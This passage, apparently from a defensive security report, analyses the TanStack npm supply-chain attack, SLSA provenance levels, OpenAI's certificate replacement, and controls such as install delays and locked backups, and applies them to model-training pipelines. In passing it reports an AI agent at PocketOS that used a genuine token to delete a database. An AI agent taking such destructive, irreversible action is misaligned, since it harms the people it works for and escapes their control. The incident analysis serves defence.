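4. The code read a temporary identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish and sign the packages.

The resulting records listed the right project, release process and build service, so a company that checked all three would have accepted the packages. The records were accurate, but attackers controlled the build they described.

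Several early reports described the packages as meeting SLSA Build Level 3. The SLSA project disputes this and places the npm registry's built-in provenance at Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 adds isolation, so that one build cannot tamper with another's cache or reach the signing credentials. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but the distinction is sound, because isolation would have broken the second step of this attack. But reaching Level 3 on GitHub currently requires developers to use a shared release process, so they must trust whoever controls that process.

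Other measures could have caught the attack afterwards. Both release runs that published malicious packages failed because TanStack's tests had detected a problem, but the attacker had already used the stolen token to publish the packages. SLSA suggests an alert whenever a failed run publishes something, which would have fired within minutes. Independent rebuilding is slower but more thorough. A second party builds the package from the same source on its own machines, and a difference between the two results reveals tampering.

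The same weakness could affect the example company's models. If one training job can leave files behind for the next, an intruder could use an unimportant job to corrupt an important one, and the company's software would sign the result with an accurate bill of materials. Each training job should therefore start from a clean environment, with the signing key on a machine that the job cannot reach. AIBoMGen's design is a step toward this because it keeps developers' code out of the training process.

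The malware reached OpenAI through two employees' computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of code repositories and the theft of "limited credential material". The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its applications for iOS, macOS and Windows. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, but it replaced them all and told Mac users to update their applications by 12 June.

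A Mac application normally needs notarisation, a check by Apple, as well as the developer's signature. OpenAI worked with the platform companies to block new notarisations under the old certificate, so macOS would by default have refused a fake application signed with a stolen key. This let OpenAI leave the old certificate valid for a month while its customers updated. For the example company, the separate approval record has the same role as notarisation, and it helps only if a thief who steals the signing key cannot also write approvals.

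After an earlier attack involving Axios, a JavaScript package, OpenAI began setting its package software to refuse anything published too recently. This setting would have stopped the download, but the two computers did not yet have it. Reinhardt reports in *TanStack published its npm supply-chain postmortem* that an outside researcher spotted the malicious TanStack versions within 20 minutes. Even a one-day waiting period would therefore have been long enough.

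| Control at the company that downloads | Fake OpenAI model | TanStack packages |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any valid signature | No protection | No protection |
| Require the expected publisher's signature | Stops it, if the real publisher signs | No protection |
| Allow only safe weight formats | No protection | Not relevant |
| Wait a week before using anything new | Stops the main repository, but not the six older ones | Stops it |
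| Try new downloads on a machine without secrets | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

Waiting to install new packages works only if someone else examines them in the meantime, as the researcher did here. It would probably work less well for models, because six similar repositories had been online for 13 days. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so a company needs a way to make exceptions.

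### What the cases have in common

Every incident except the fake model relied on access that the system accepted as legitimate, and none required breaking encryption. The agent at PocketOS used a genuine token, Codefinger used genuine keys, Storm-0501 used a genuine administrative role, and the TanStack attackers used a genuine release process. In theory, narrower permissions would have prevented or limited more of these incidents than any other single control.

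A company can restore a deleted database from a locked copy, and the lock need not last long because the loss is usually obvious at once. Stolen passwords and certificates have to be replaced, because they cannot be made secret again. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the fake model's script on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every credential stored on it, and OpenAI replaced its certificates although it had no evidence of misuse. Locked storage helps little with this, except by preserving the logs that show which secrets the intruder could have reached.

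Detailed public accounts of a company recovering from retention-locked copies are hard to find. Railway recovered PocketOS's data from copies that the agent's single request could not reach. A lock is meant to guarantee that protection, but Railway does not describe the copies as locked. Storm-0501 encountered storage it could not delete, but the published accounts do not describe anyone restoring data from it. Sophos' survey did not report how many victims had immutable backups.

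The shortage of such accounts doesn't mean that locks seldom work, because a company that restores its files overnight has little reason to tell anyone, while one that loses its customers' bookings cannot hide the loss. Suppose thieves with stolen keys attack 1,000 companies, of which 800 have locked copies and recover. If 1% of those 800 publish an account and 20% of the other 200 end up in the news, there will be 8 reports of recovery and 40 of loss. Five in six of the reported victims would then have had no locked copies, compared with one in five of all victims.
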